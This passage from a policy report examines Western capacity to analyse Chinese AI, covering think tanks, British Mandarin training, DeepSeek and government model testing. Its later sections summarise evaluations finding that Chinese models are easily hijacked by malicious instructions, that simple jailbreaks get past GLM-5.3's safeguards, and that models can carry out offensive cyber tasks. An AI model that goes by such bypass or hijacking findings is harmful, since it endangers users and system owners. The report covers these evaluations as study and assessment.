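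Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing that specialises in AI safety and governance, does similar work. It writes for foreign readers in an English newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. In October 2023 it published *State of AI Safety in China*, a long report in English on Chinese technical research, regulation, diplomacy and expert opinion, which it has since updated. Concordia had a whole team working solely on China and AI safety, although Schneider had written a few months earlier that the researcher he hoped to hire would be, to his knowledge, the only one in the English-speaking world doing so.

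Concordia's staff can attend Chinese conferences and talk to researchers an analyst in Washington may never meet. Concordia also takes part in the work it describes, and in July 2025 it published a framework with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory for managing the risks of the most advanced models. An organisation in that position has good reasons not to criticise Chinese officials or laboratories harshly, so its reports are a better guide to which safety work exists than to how seriously the authorities take it.

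### Many applicants, few junior jobs

In 2022 Schneider estimated that American think tanks and similar employers, such as the consultancy Eurasia Group, had about 25 full-time openings a year for China analysts under 26. Many of these jobs required an expensive two-year master's degree. Most graduates then had to intern for six months or more, for minimum wage at best, before getting a proper job with a salary in the mid-five figures. Schneider thought that a disproportionate number of those who persisted came from wealthy families.

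Little had changed by 2025, when ChinaTalk's career guide *Policy* warned that there were more applicants than jobs and that even people with proven expertise in Chinese technology would struggle to find work. Graduates might have to intern for $15 to $20 an hour without health insurance. The same people could earn three times as much in technology, finance or consulting. If everything went right for twenty years, someone might earn $150,000 to $250,000 as a senior fellow.

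An early-career analyst quoted in *Entering the foreign policy community in 2026* (Staniland, 2026) warns that research internships at well-known think tanks attract hundreds of applicants each time. As a student, the analyst spent hundreds of hours organising a conference with National Taiwan University, and got a first think-tank internship partly through one of the guest speakers.

A field can have too few experts even when it has too many applicants. Most applicants for a junior position on Chinese AI lack at least one of the skills it needs. When Schneider planned his AI safety position in 2023, he thought the greatest risk was that few candidates would combine knowledge of Chinese and China's political system with an interest in AI and good writing. People usually acquire the missing skills at work, over several years. Employers who create few junior positions therefore limit the number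 of experts they can hire later.

Project grants make this worse. A typical corporate project of under $250,000 pays for one senior fellow for a year and leaves little or nothing for an assistant. A think tank unsure whether its grant will be renewed cannot easily promise a graduate two years of work, and a deadline is a reason to hire someone who already knows the subject. Senior staff also have to spend time raising the next grant. People were still making the complaint in April 2026, when Schneider (2026) discussed it in *The Think Tank New Breed (IFP + FAI)* with Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress and Max Bodach of the Foundation for American Innovation, two think tanks that are trying to work differently.

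CSET's early record suggests that longer funding can help analysts become experts. Schneider gave the examples of Saif Khan, the lawyer who became an authority on chips, and Remco Zwetsloot, who was working on a political science doctorate that had little to do with immigration. Within about two years, Zwetsloot knew more than almost anyone about policy on highly skilled migrants. Schneider thought both men succeeded because CSET gave them time and colleagues to learn from, and he did not think either was uniquely talented.

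More money alone would not be enough, according to a reviewer of Schneider and Prasad's draft who had spent almost a decade in junior and mid-level jobs at a leading Washington think tank. The reviewer wrote that think tanks would rather spend extra funds on senior scholars and research trips, and that some senior scholars saw looking after assistants as a drain on their time. The reviewer thought Brookings had serious problems of this kind but praised CSET and, above all, the Center for a New American Security. If the reviewer is right, a donor who wants more analysts has to pay for junior posts specifically and choose employers who will train the people in them.

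Schneider and Prasad proposed something close to that. They thought $10 million over two years could double the number of young China analysts entering the field. Doubling 25 openings a year would add about 50 people over two years, at a cost of $200,000 each, enough for two or three years of salary and some language study in Taiwan. No donor seems to have adopted the plan on that scale. At least four of Open Philanthropy's six gifts to RAND helped pay for training, but in technology policy generally.

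In the meantime, Schneider advises students to start their own newsletters. He offers to comment on their work once they have written three posts they are proud of, and points out that plenty of interesting Chinese sources still have no English summary. The advice is sensible and has worked for several people he names. But it also requires applicants to train themselves, unpaid, before an employer will consider them, which is easiest for people who do not need paid work in the evenings.

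## Research capacity in Europe and Australia, 2013 to 2026

Germany, Britain and Australia have paid for some expertise of their own, although their officials can also read American work such as CSET reports and ChinaTalk. In Germany, a private foundation created an independent research institute, which several ministries now help to fund. Britain has put most of its effort into training civil servants. The Australian government owns a well-known think tank, but American grants reportedly paid for most of its research on China. Of the three, Germany seems to get the most published work on AI that draws directly on Chinese texts.

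### MERICS and the China Tech Observatory

Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, set up the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin in 2013 and was its only funder until 2018, according to MERICS. In 2024 the foundation still supplied 52.6% of a budget of just under €4 million, according to MERICS's *Transparency* page, and it has promised €12 million for 2024 to 2028. The German Foreign Office agreed in 2024 to add €500,000 a year (Stiftung Mercator 2024). Both funders support the institute as a whole, so MERICS does not need a separate grant for each subject it studies. But its entire budget, which also has to cover Chinese politics, society and trade, is less than a third of what CSET received from Open Philanthropy in an average year.

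In March 2021, the Chinese government sanctioned MERICS and several European politicians and researchers on the same day that the EU sanctioned Chinese officials over abuses in Xinjiang. China barred the people on its list and their families from the mainland, Hong Kong and Macau, and restricted dealings with organisations linked to them. A sanctioned institute has to rely more on written sources and on people its staff can meet elsewhere. That probably harms research on AI less than research on local politics, because companies and ministries publish so much about AI online.

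Germany's federal research ministry funds MERICS's China Tech Observatory, a three-year project that follows China's progress in AI, semiconductors, biotechnology and quantum technology. According to the Bundestag's lobby register (*Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026), the ministry gave MERICS between €160,000 and €170,000 in 2025. That sum also covered two other projects, one on corporate innovation and one on the military use of civilian research, so the observatory's share would pay for one or two researchers at most.

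Its main product on AI so far is *China's Drive Toward Self-Reliance in Artificial Intelligence* (Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi, 2025), a 27-page report from July 2025 that divides the industry into chips, software frameworks, and models and applications. The report's figures show that the state strongly favours chips. The third phase of the national chip fund, announced in 2024, came to 340 billion yuan, while model developers mostly get vouchers from local governments, which typically cover 20 to 50% of the cost of computing power.

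The voucher research shows what Chinese-language work can add. MERICS mapped the schemes using the policies of about 30 provinces, cities and districts, and found that Shenzhen's was the most generous, at up to 500 million yuan a year in total.

Huawei wants Chinese developers to use its framework, MindSpore, in place of the American-made PyTorch and TensorFlow. In April 2025 the researchers also searched Gitee, the Chinese code-sharing site where Huawei develops MindSpore, and got 684 results for MindSpore and more than 10,000 for each of its rivals. A search count is a crude measure of use, but it is more informative than Huawei's publicity.

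Of the report's 90 endnotes, 24 cite sources in Chinese and about as many cite American think tanks, university centres and newsletters, including CSET, RAND and ChinaTalk. Chang and colleagues relied mostly on Chinese material for local subsidies, for the start-ups that had given up training large models, and for a test which found that many of 18 platforms in China offering DeepSeek's R1 model were slow or cut answers short. They relied on American research for much of their material on DeepSeek's stock of Nvidia chips, the careers of leading scientists and China's share of highly cited papers. A small European team would struggle to reproduce the expensive datasets or specialised knowledge of hardware that those subjects require.

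The report's conclusions, however, focus on Europe. It advised governments to build smaller, specialised models on Europe's industrial data rather than try to match China at every level from chips upwards. It also warned that dependence on American hardware could expose Europe to shortages or even coercion, a risk that a Washington think tank would have had little reason to study.

Between reports, the observatory posts short updates and marks each source as Chinese or English. In August 2026, MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence* page had six recent items, four of them based only on Chinese sources. One of those four reported that regulators were considering export controls on the weights of advanced models. MERICS also profiles two state-backed laboratories on the page, Shanghai AI Lab and Peng Cheng Laboratory, and notes that Europeans hardly notice institutions like Peng Cheng until the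 US government restricts them. American decisions can therefore influence which Chinese institutions Europeans notice, even when European analysts read the Chinese sources themselves.

The EU gives MERICS little money. According to the Bundestag register, the European Commission paid it between €40,000 and €50,000 for 2025, for joint research to build independent European knowledge of China. The description of this research covers society, culture, politics, the economy and foreign policy, but does not mention AI. The Commission's research programme, Horizon Europe, has also funded ReConnect China, a group of universities and institutes led by Ghent University that includes science and technology among its subjects. The European Parliament's research service published a brief on China's AI ambitions in 2021. All of this falls well short of a permanent team reading Chinese AI documents for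 EU officials.

### How many British officials read Chinese

Britain's Foreign Office measures its Mandarin capacity by counting staff who have passed an exam at C1, an advanced level on the standard European scale, or C2, the highest. Passes are valid for five years. The count was 63 in January 2022, according to a written answer to Parliament (Milling 2022, *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*). It was 64 that December, including 23 at C2 (Rutley 2022, a written answer with the same title), and 64 again in March 2025 (West 2025, *China*).

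The figure appeared to rise in November 2025, when Malhotra (2025), in *China*, reported almost 75 valid passes. But she was counting passes, and a person with both C1 and C2 could appear twice, so there may have been no increase. Steerpike, the *Spectator*'s gossip columnist, cited a freedom-of-information request showing 22 passes at C1, down from 45 in 2016. Leaving out C2 could explain some of the gap between the two counts, but probably not all of it.

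None of these figures count native speakers or people who qualified elsewhere. Malhotra (2025) said in *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, earlier that November, that the department had no complete central record of its staff's languages and that compiling one would cost too much. The figures also do not show what the speakers do. A diplomat who passed C1 may be negotiating visas or running a consulate, and nothing published suggests how many could follow a Chinese paper on machine learning.

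Training more Mandarin-speaking officers is slow. The New Statesman reported that a Foreign Office Mandarin course takes 22 months and costs up to £68,670 per officer, including travel and accommodation, and that about 14 people a year reach the standard. At the maximum price, training 14 officers would cost about £960,000.

The Cabinet Office's China Capability Programme, one of the UK government's main China programmes, spent £840,229 of its £1.6 million budget in its first year, 2022–23, according to the government's *Annual Review 22/23*. The money paid for expert panels, research reports and courses, including two days of training on Chinese technology for 120 officials. The reviewers found that the Cabinet Office did not have the staff or structure to run complicated projects, and that the programme's framework for measuring results was incomplete. The Foreign Office had a separate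 China programme, so total spending was higher. In 2023 the government promised to double its funding for China skills, but the number of qualified Mandarin speakers was the same in March 2025 as in December 2022.

David Lammy, then Foreign Secretary, told Parliament in June 2025 that "far too few mandarins speak Mandarin" (UK government transcript). He also said that more than 1,000 civil servants had received training on China policy in the previous year. Emily Thornberry, chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, apparently took this to mean 1,000 Mandarin speakers. At a hearing in July, she asked how the plan fitted with cuts of 15 to 25% in Foreign Office staff (UK Parliament transcript).

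Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the Foreign Secretary following up on the oral evidence session* (2025), a parliamentary tracking site's summary of Lammy's follow-up letter, says that over 1,200 people had received Mandarin training. It also quotes the letter as saying "over 1.20" of the roughly 1,000 trainees, evidently a garbled number. The site's summary of later letters, *Correspondence with the Foreign Secretary following up on the oral evidence session* (2026), gives the number as more than 120, which is much more plausible. These were learners at all levels, so most of them probably could not yet read a policy document.

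The Foreign Office has created a China Pathway for graduate recruits, with a series of China-related jobs and Mandarin lessons. It starts with the 2026 intake and will take only "a small number" of people, according to Malhotra (2025) in *Mandarin Language*.

More language teaching may be the wrong remedy. The Tony Blair Institute's *Reimagining the UK's China Capabilities* (2024) argued that part-time Mandarin courses waste money, because a learner needs about 2,200 hours to reach professional proficiency. The institute recommended intensive training for a few committed linguists and courses in English on how China works for everyone else. It also blamed the government's shortage of China expertise on security vetting, which often excludes people with close family in China, and on a career system that moves specialists to new jobs just as they begin to understand the subject. The government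 then has to train replacements itself, many of whom have spent little time in China and learn from the same material. The institute advises governments and wanted some of the money to go to think tanks, but its point about the hours needed to learn Mandarin is hard to dispute.

### Where Britain gets its analysis

Britain buys some of its expertise on China from MERICS, a German institute. In 2024 a British public body paid MERICS between €70,000 and €80,000 for a two-day course on China's technological capabilities, according to the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025). In 2025 the Foreign Office gave the institute more than three times as much as the European Commission did, for a study of clean energy and a confidential project whose subject is not listed in the register.

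Oxford has been more important for starting analysts' careers than for supplying analysis to Whitehall. Jeffrey Ding and Helen Toner both had early ties to the university's Centre for the Governance of AI but now work at American institutions. A newer group, the Oxford China Policy Lab, studies US-China competition over AI and other technologies.

Public records don't show how much British officials depend on American analysis, but the habit is old. Under BBC Monitoring's agreement with FBIS, British readers of translated Chinese news were often reading what Americans had selected. Officials now also have access to shared intelligence, and some of the Foreign Office's Mandarin speakers can check disputed passages. But a few dozen linguists with other jobs cannot produce regular British analysis of Chinese AI.

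### The Australian Strategic Policy Institute

The Australian government founded the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) in 2001 and owns it outright. The defence minister appoints its council, which includes nominees of the prime minister and the leader of the opposition, according to ASPI's *2025-26 Corporate Plan* (2026). Under its charter, ASPI is nevertheless meant to give the government alternative advice. It had 66 staff in June 2025, more than CSET, but they also work on subjects such as the defence budget, food security and climate risk (*2024–25 Annual Report*, ASPI, 2025).

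The Defence Department gives ASPI about A$4 million a year in long-term funding, according to *The “Kill-ASPI” Review for the Australian Labour Government* (Jennings, 2025), a defence of the institute by its former head. Other Australian agencies and foreign governments pay for particular projects. Defence and ASPI also agree on a list of research projects each year. In 2024–25 its themes included deterrence, Indo-Pacific security and the defence industry, but not Chinese technology.

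American grants helped to fill that gap. The *Wall Street Journal* found that US government money made up only 10 to 12% of ASPI's funding but had paid for about 70% of its research on China since 2019. The state-owned *China Daily* repeated these figures, along with a statement by Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, that the institute had no credibility. The ministry has an interest in discrediting ASPI, which has published damaging research on Xinjiang, and the source of a grant does not make a finding false. But ASPI still depended on the US government for most of its China research funding, although it is Australian-owned and gets most of its income in Australia.

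The State Department also paid for ASPI's best-known work on technology, the Critical Technology Tracker, which appeared in March 2023. The researchers wrote search terms for 44 technologies and used them to find papers in Web of Science, a database of academic journals. They kept the most-cited tenth of the papers on each technology, divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, and ranked countries by their share. China came first in 37 of the 44 technologies, and by the end of 2025 it led in 66 of 74.

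The tracker measures research papers, but newspapers often reported these rankings as showing that China leads the world in most technologies. A country can publish excellent papers about jet engines and still import the engines. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality. The economists Shumin Qiu, Claudia Steinwender and Pierre Azoulay found in *Paper Tiger?* (2024) that Chinese scientists cite their compatriots unusually often, even allowing for the country's size. After correcting for this, they ranked China fourth in science overall. The same habit would inflate China's position in ASPI's tracker, which they did not test.

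The method has further problems when applied to AI. Companies keep many of their most valuable techniques secret, so a laboratory that stops publishing will seem to fall behind even as its models improve. In 2023 the tracker ranked the United States first in natural language processing, the field behind chatbots, and China first in several other kinds of AI. An official could use these rankings to see where Chinese universities were strong, but not to judge how good a Chinese model was or what the state planned to do with it.

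The tracker also required very little Chinese, because most of the papers in Web of Science are in English. ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker, from 2019, required a great deal, because it used Chinese-language sources to profile universities' links with the armed forces and security agencies. It helps anyone who needs to check a research partner in AI, although most entries describe institutions rather than the technology they develop.

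In early 2025 the Trump administration paused State Department grants, and ASPI had to suspend some of its China research, according to Capital Brief's *ASPI suspends China research as Trump’s cuts bite*. ASPI kept its technology tracker running and updated it that December. Shortly before the grant pause, the Australian government had decided to stop funding the institute's Washington office after June 2025. It did so on the advice of Peter Varghese, a former head of the foreign ministry who had reviewed public spending on strategic research. Jennings saw the review as the latest of several attempts by officials to silence the institute. According to ASPI, Varghese had also praised its groundbreaking work in controversial areas such as China and human rights.

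Varghese's other recommendations may affect research on Chinese AI more. From 2027, ASPI is due to compete for government grants instead of receiving direct support for its running costs. The Australian Government has also said that ministers will agree on research priorities for the whole field each year. If these include Chinese AI, the government could for the first time become the main funder of ASPI's work on the subject. Otherwise, ASPI will have to find another sponsor for that work or use money raised for other purposes.

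## DeepSeek and the demand from governments, 2025 and 2026

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. A week later, technology shares fell around the world. Many investors and politicians had never heard of DeepSeek. But its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had explained his plans to a Chinese reporter twenty months earlier, and ChinaTalk had published a later interview with him in English while R1 was still a preview.

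### What analysts had written about DeepSeek

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades with mathematical models. Liang had been in business for more than a decade before he gave his first public interview, to the Chinese business outlet Waves, which published it as *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). He said the fund's work on large AI models had no direct connection with finance, so he had put it into a new company. Waves interviewed him again the following year, and ChinaTalk translated the second interview.

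| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 May 2023 | Waves publishes Liang's first interview, in Chinese |
| July 2024 | Waves publishes his second interview, in Chinese |
| Late November 2024 | ChinaTalk publishes the second interview in English, with notes |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases its V3 model and a technical paper in English |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 27 January 2025 | Technology shares fall, and President Trump calls DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry |

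In their introduction to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, the translators called the company "the Chinese AI lab to watch". They also described most of what surprised people in January. They explained how DeepSeek could afford to charge developers so little that it started a price war in China. Its engineers had invented multi-head latent attention, which compresses what a model keeps in memory about the text so far, and they also used a "mixture of experts", in which only a small part of the model works on each word. Both make a model cheaper to run. High-Flyer paid for everything, and DeepSeek had promised to release all its models openly.

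The translators' introduction was premature in saying that R1 had beaten OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning benchmarks, since DeepSeek had released only a preview version. Its statement that DeepSeek had no plans to raise outside money is now out of date. In late July 2026, minutes of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors leaked, and ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* examined them closely for clues to his motives.

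Singling out DeepSeek was still a good judgement, though newsletters recommend many companies and nobody counts the ones that never become important. Other specialists had expected less of China. In a comment to ChinaTalk, a former interviewee admitted predicting in October 2023 that China would lag for a while. The prediction rested partly on hearsay that China's rules for AI models were much stricter.

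### Why so few decision-makers noticed

DeepSeek had done little to attract outside attention. According to the Reuters profile *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, Liang had avoided the press apart from the two Waves interviews, and the company had chosen to focus on research instead of apps. It did not launch its free assistant until January 2025. The few outsiders who came across the translation may not have believed it. ArnoldIT's blog post *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (31 December 2024) summarised ChinaTalk's introduction under a title that suggests some doubt.

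Language was part of the problem. The second interview took about four months to reach English readers, an example of the translation gap Jeffrey Ding had described in 2019. But ChinaTalk already had tens of thousands of subscribers, some of them in government, so a few officials had probably received the translation. It is not publicly known whether the intelligence agencies had briefed anyone about DeepSeek. The timing was also bad, because R1 came out on the day Trump took office, when many technology policy officials were leaving or had not yet arrived.

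Language does not explain the confusion over DeepSeek's spending either. Fortune (2025) reported widespread doubt about the claim that the company had built its latest model in two months for under $6 million. Some experts called the figure exaggerated or false. DeepSeek had stated in its English paper on V3 that the sum covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. Anyone who read the paper would have known not to compare the figure with a Western laboratory's whole budget. Nvidia nevertheless lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January.

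Attention in Washington soon moved from the company to American policy. In early 2025, Schneider and the investor Kevin Xu discussed how typical the company was of Chinese innovation and what it should mean for export controls in *DeepSeek*, an episode of Schneider's podcast. Officials also wanted to know how good Chinese models really were.

### How CAISI tests Chinese models

The US government's most regular public assessments of Chinese models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's NIST. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set it up in June 2025 to replace the US AI Safety Institute. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reported that the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, and NIST uses the name CAISSI for the centre in its newest notices.

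CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. The American models did better on nearly all of them, especially in software engineering and cybersecurity. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack with malicious text that diverts an AI agent from its task. They repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. CAISI judged DeepSeek's models more expensive, but this result depends on comparing the cost of similar performance instead of the listed price.

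The centre's latest assessment of a Chinese model, dated 17 September 2026, covered GLM-5.3 from Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad. The House chairmen cited its cyber rating two months later. The centre's methods are easiest to follow in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which CAISI wrote with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. They released it on 23 July, a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3.

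The testers used two main tasks. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, consists of 41 real security flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. It gets credit for milestones from crashing the program to "arbitrary code execution", which lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The other task, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

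| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 |
| Step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven. Shen (2026) reports the American average on ExploitBench in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, and notes that the testers did not name the American models, so readers cannot tell which products K3 trailed.

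The tests have other limits. The simulated network had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so the scores do not describe the versions that customers use. They could run only a few tests on K3 because of how it was hosted. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

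To compare models over time, CAISI puts them on a single scale, using an approach based on item response theory, a method from educational testing. Analysts use the record of which models solved which tasks to estimate every model's ability and every task's difficulty together. In the usual form of such a scale, a model of ability *a* facing a task of difficulty *d* has odds of success of 10^((*a* − *d*)/400). An extra 400 points therefore multiplies the odds by ten, which raises an even chance of success to about ten in eleven. Kimi K3's place on the scale is less certain than other models' because it depends on ExploitBench alone.

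A tester needs no Chinese for any of this, since the work consists of code and network commands. Chinese does matter in tests of censorship. When CAISI examined Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, it found the model heavily censored in Chinese, at a rate similar to the most censored Chinese model it had tested. The model was relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, so a tester who used only English would have underestimated the censorship. Testing for party narratives also requires a tester who knows those narratives.

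CAISI's estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models differ slightly from others. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. DeepSeek itself admitted to a gap of three to six months, which the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, quoted and considered broadly consistent with other estimates of about seven months. For cybersecurity alone, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's study for Epoch AI, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. DeepSeek has an interest in reporting a small gap, and CAISI works for a government that wants to show American models are better. Their figures are close enough that neither can be badly wrong, but they cover different skills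 and should not be averaged.

CAISI's findings on security go out of date quickly. *Red Lines*, a report published by the Center for a New American Security on 1 June 2026, warned that advanced Chinese AI posed "a serious and growing threat" and stated that DeepSeek agents are 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. That figure comes from CAISI's 2025 evaluation, which tested a DeepSeek model from May of that year. Six weeks after *Red Lines*, CAISI (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack than the other open Chinese models it had tested, but added that anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can get around the model's safeguards.

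### Analysts who work for Congress

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has a small professional staff who cover China's trade, armed forces and technology together. Five of them wrote the Commission's *China Bulletin* of 4 March 2026, which discussed military drones near Taiwan, cryptocurrency, loss-making Chinese factories, an International Monetary Fund review, a trade agreement with Taiwan, and Alibaba's new Qwen3.5 model.

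The item on Qwen3.5 was careful in some ways. The staff attributed claims about memory use and spatial reasoning to Alibaba, and checked the model's performance and price against data from Artificial Analysis, an independent American tester. They noted that Google had released a higher-scoring model three days later. But they called Qwen3.5 Alibaba's first vision-language model, one that learns from images as well as text, when Alibaba had been releasing such models under the name Qwen-VL since 2023. The mistake was small, but someone who followed Chinese models closely would have caught it before it reached congressional staff.

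The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has been more combative. In *DeepSeek Unmasked*, published in April 2025, it accused the company of sending Americans' data to China, shaping answers to suit the party, copying American models and using Nvidia chips that the US government may have barred it from buying. The accusation about data applies to DeepSeek's own app and website. Downloading the model and running it on American computers does not send data to China.

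In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the China and Homeland Security committees reported on those downloaded models. The Record (2026), a cybersecurity news site, summarised their report in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They found that start-ups and large American companies were adopting Chinese models because the models were cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker, Anysphere. They called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

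Three well-known companies are good evidence that serious businesses use Chinese models, but they don't show how many do. The evidence of danger is more mixed. CAISI's work supports the claims about weak safeguards and hijacking, at least for the models it tested. The claim that Beijing wants to create dependence relies on the Chinese quotations, which vary in authority.

The chairmen recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. Such a ban would probably not stop a travel company from using a Chinese model for its own customers. It might use an American model instead if one were as cheap and as easy to adapt, because the companies chose Chinese models for those reasons.

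### What is public about government staffing

The intelligence agencies do not publish how many of their staff work on China, let alone on Chinese AI. The CIA created a China Mission Center in October 2021. In January 2024 William Burns, then the CIA's director, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the agency had more than doubled the share of its budget devoted to China in two years and was hiring and training more Mandarin speakers. The increase in budget share does not show how many of the new staff understand machine learning. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. The officials were concerned with protecting American laboratories rather than analysing Chinese ones, though both tasks need some of the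 same people.

Two Commerce Department groups clearly need such analysts. CAISI tests the models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips American companies may sell to China. Neither seems to have published how many of its staff read Chinese. The public summary of the Kimi K3 tests doesn't name anyone, whereas the commission's bulletin names its five authors, so readers can look up their backgrounds.

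CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 shows that the centre collects some information about the companies as well as the models. CAISI described Zhipu's origins among researchers at Tsinghua University, its stock-market listing in Hong Kong in January 2026 and its plans for another in Shanghai. But the report's two stated sources for judging the model were CAISI's own tests and Zhipu's published results. Officials would need another source to learn why Zhipu releases its models openly or what the Chinese government expects in return.

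### What American AI companies publish about Chinese rivals

American AI companies can test Chinese models as well as any government can, but they also compete with the models' developers. After DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it impressive for its price and promised that OpenAI would "obviously deliver much better models". By 2026 the American companies were also publishing warnings about the safety of their rivals' models.

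Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Three days later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with cyber skills close to the best available, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Zhipu had published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks and held back the weights for two weeks while security partners tested it.

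In September, Anthropic published a much more detailed study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared the model with Anthropic's Claude models. It found that GLM-5.3, like Claude Mythos Preview, was very good at building complete cyberattacks without human help. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The study concluded that the release had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

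One of the five authors was Cole McFaul, apparently the same man who worked on CSET's study of Chinese military contracts. If so, he now uses his expertise on China to help a company assess its competitors.

Anthropic has a large commercial stake in these findings. It had released Mythos Preview only to trusted partners, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A free model with similar skills makes such restrictions less effective and threatens Anthropic's prices. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, wrote for the research firm SemiAnalysis that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's annualised revenue of more than $65 billion. They thought nobody had done economically valuable work with R1, the model that caused the panic of 2025. They wrote that the result would be "disastrous" for the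 leading laboratories' profit margins if open models stayed good enough at a fraction of the price.

The claim about GLM-5.3's abilities is still credible, because CAISI and Epoch AI also ranked it as the best open-weight model for cyber work. Even the headline of Abdullahi (2026), *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, fits Epoch's estimate of the gap. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about four months before GLM-5.3 came out, so a model that only approached it would be somewhat more than four months behind.

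The comparison of safeguards is of limited use. Anthropic runs its models on servers it controls and can block a request or close an account, but Zhipu gave up that control when it published the weights. A skilled attacker with a private copy can remove the safeguards, so the bypass rates matter mostly for people without that skill. Outsiders can repeat the tests on GLM-5.3 without asking Zhipu, but they would have needed Anthropic's permission to compare it with Mythos Preview.

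## The supply of Mandarin speakers, 2019 to 2026

Analysts need to read Chinese to find out why Zhipu released GLM-5.3, though anyone with enough computers can test the model. Enrolments in Chinese courses at American universities fell by about a quarter between 2013 and 2021. The number of Americans studying in mainland China fell much further, from more than 11,000 in 2018/19 to 211 in 2021/22, and had recovered only to 1,749 by 2023/24. American universities also teach mathematics and computing to tens of thousands of Chinese citizens, who can read the language, but US rules keep nearly all of them out of classified work.

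### How long it takes to read Chinese

US government agencies grade language ability from 0 to 5 on the Interagency Language Roundtable scale. A reader at level 2 can follow simple texts on familiar subjects. A reader at level 3, the professional standard, can read news and reports on unfamiliar subjects at normal speed and miss very little. Level 4 readers also catch shades of style and implication, and level 5 readers match an educated native reader. An analyst needs at least level 3 to skim Chinese policy documents. Noticing that a ministry has quietly changed a stock phrase requires something closer to level 4, although knowledge of the subject can make up for weaker Chinese.

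The Foreign Service Institute, which trains American diplomats, allows 88 weeks of full-time study, or about 2,200 class hours, to bring an English speaker to level 3 in Mandarin. It allows about 30 weeks for Spanish. The British Foreign Office's Mandarin course is about as long, at 22 months. The course at the US armed forces' Defense Language Institute takes 64 weeks, but the institute has traditionally let students graduate at level 2 in reading.

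At five hours a week over a 30-week academic year, university students get 600 hours of teaching in four years, a little over a quarter of what a diplomat receives. A year of intensive classes in Beijing or Taipei, at 20 hours a week for 40 weeks, would add 800 hours, as well as the practice that comes from living there. Students who never study abroad are therefore unlikely to reach level 3 by graduation unless they grew up with the language.

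The State Department has its own school but still cannot always find qualified people. In 2016, people who did not meet the language requirement held nearly a quarter of its overseas positions, according to The Conversation's *Fewer U.S. college students are studying a foreign language*. That figure covers all languages, and the shortfall was worse for difficult ones such as Arabic and Dari.

### Chinese courses at American universities

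The Modern Language Association (MLA), an American association of language and literature scholars, has surveyed university language courses at intervals since 1958. It counted about 61,000 enrolments in Chinese in 2013 and reported a fall of 13.1% by 2016, though *US postsecondary enrollments in Mandarin fall* (Pinyin.info, 2018) suggests the true fall was larger. Enrolments then fell by more than 14% between 2016 and 2021, according to Seewald (2023), leaving about 45,000.

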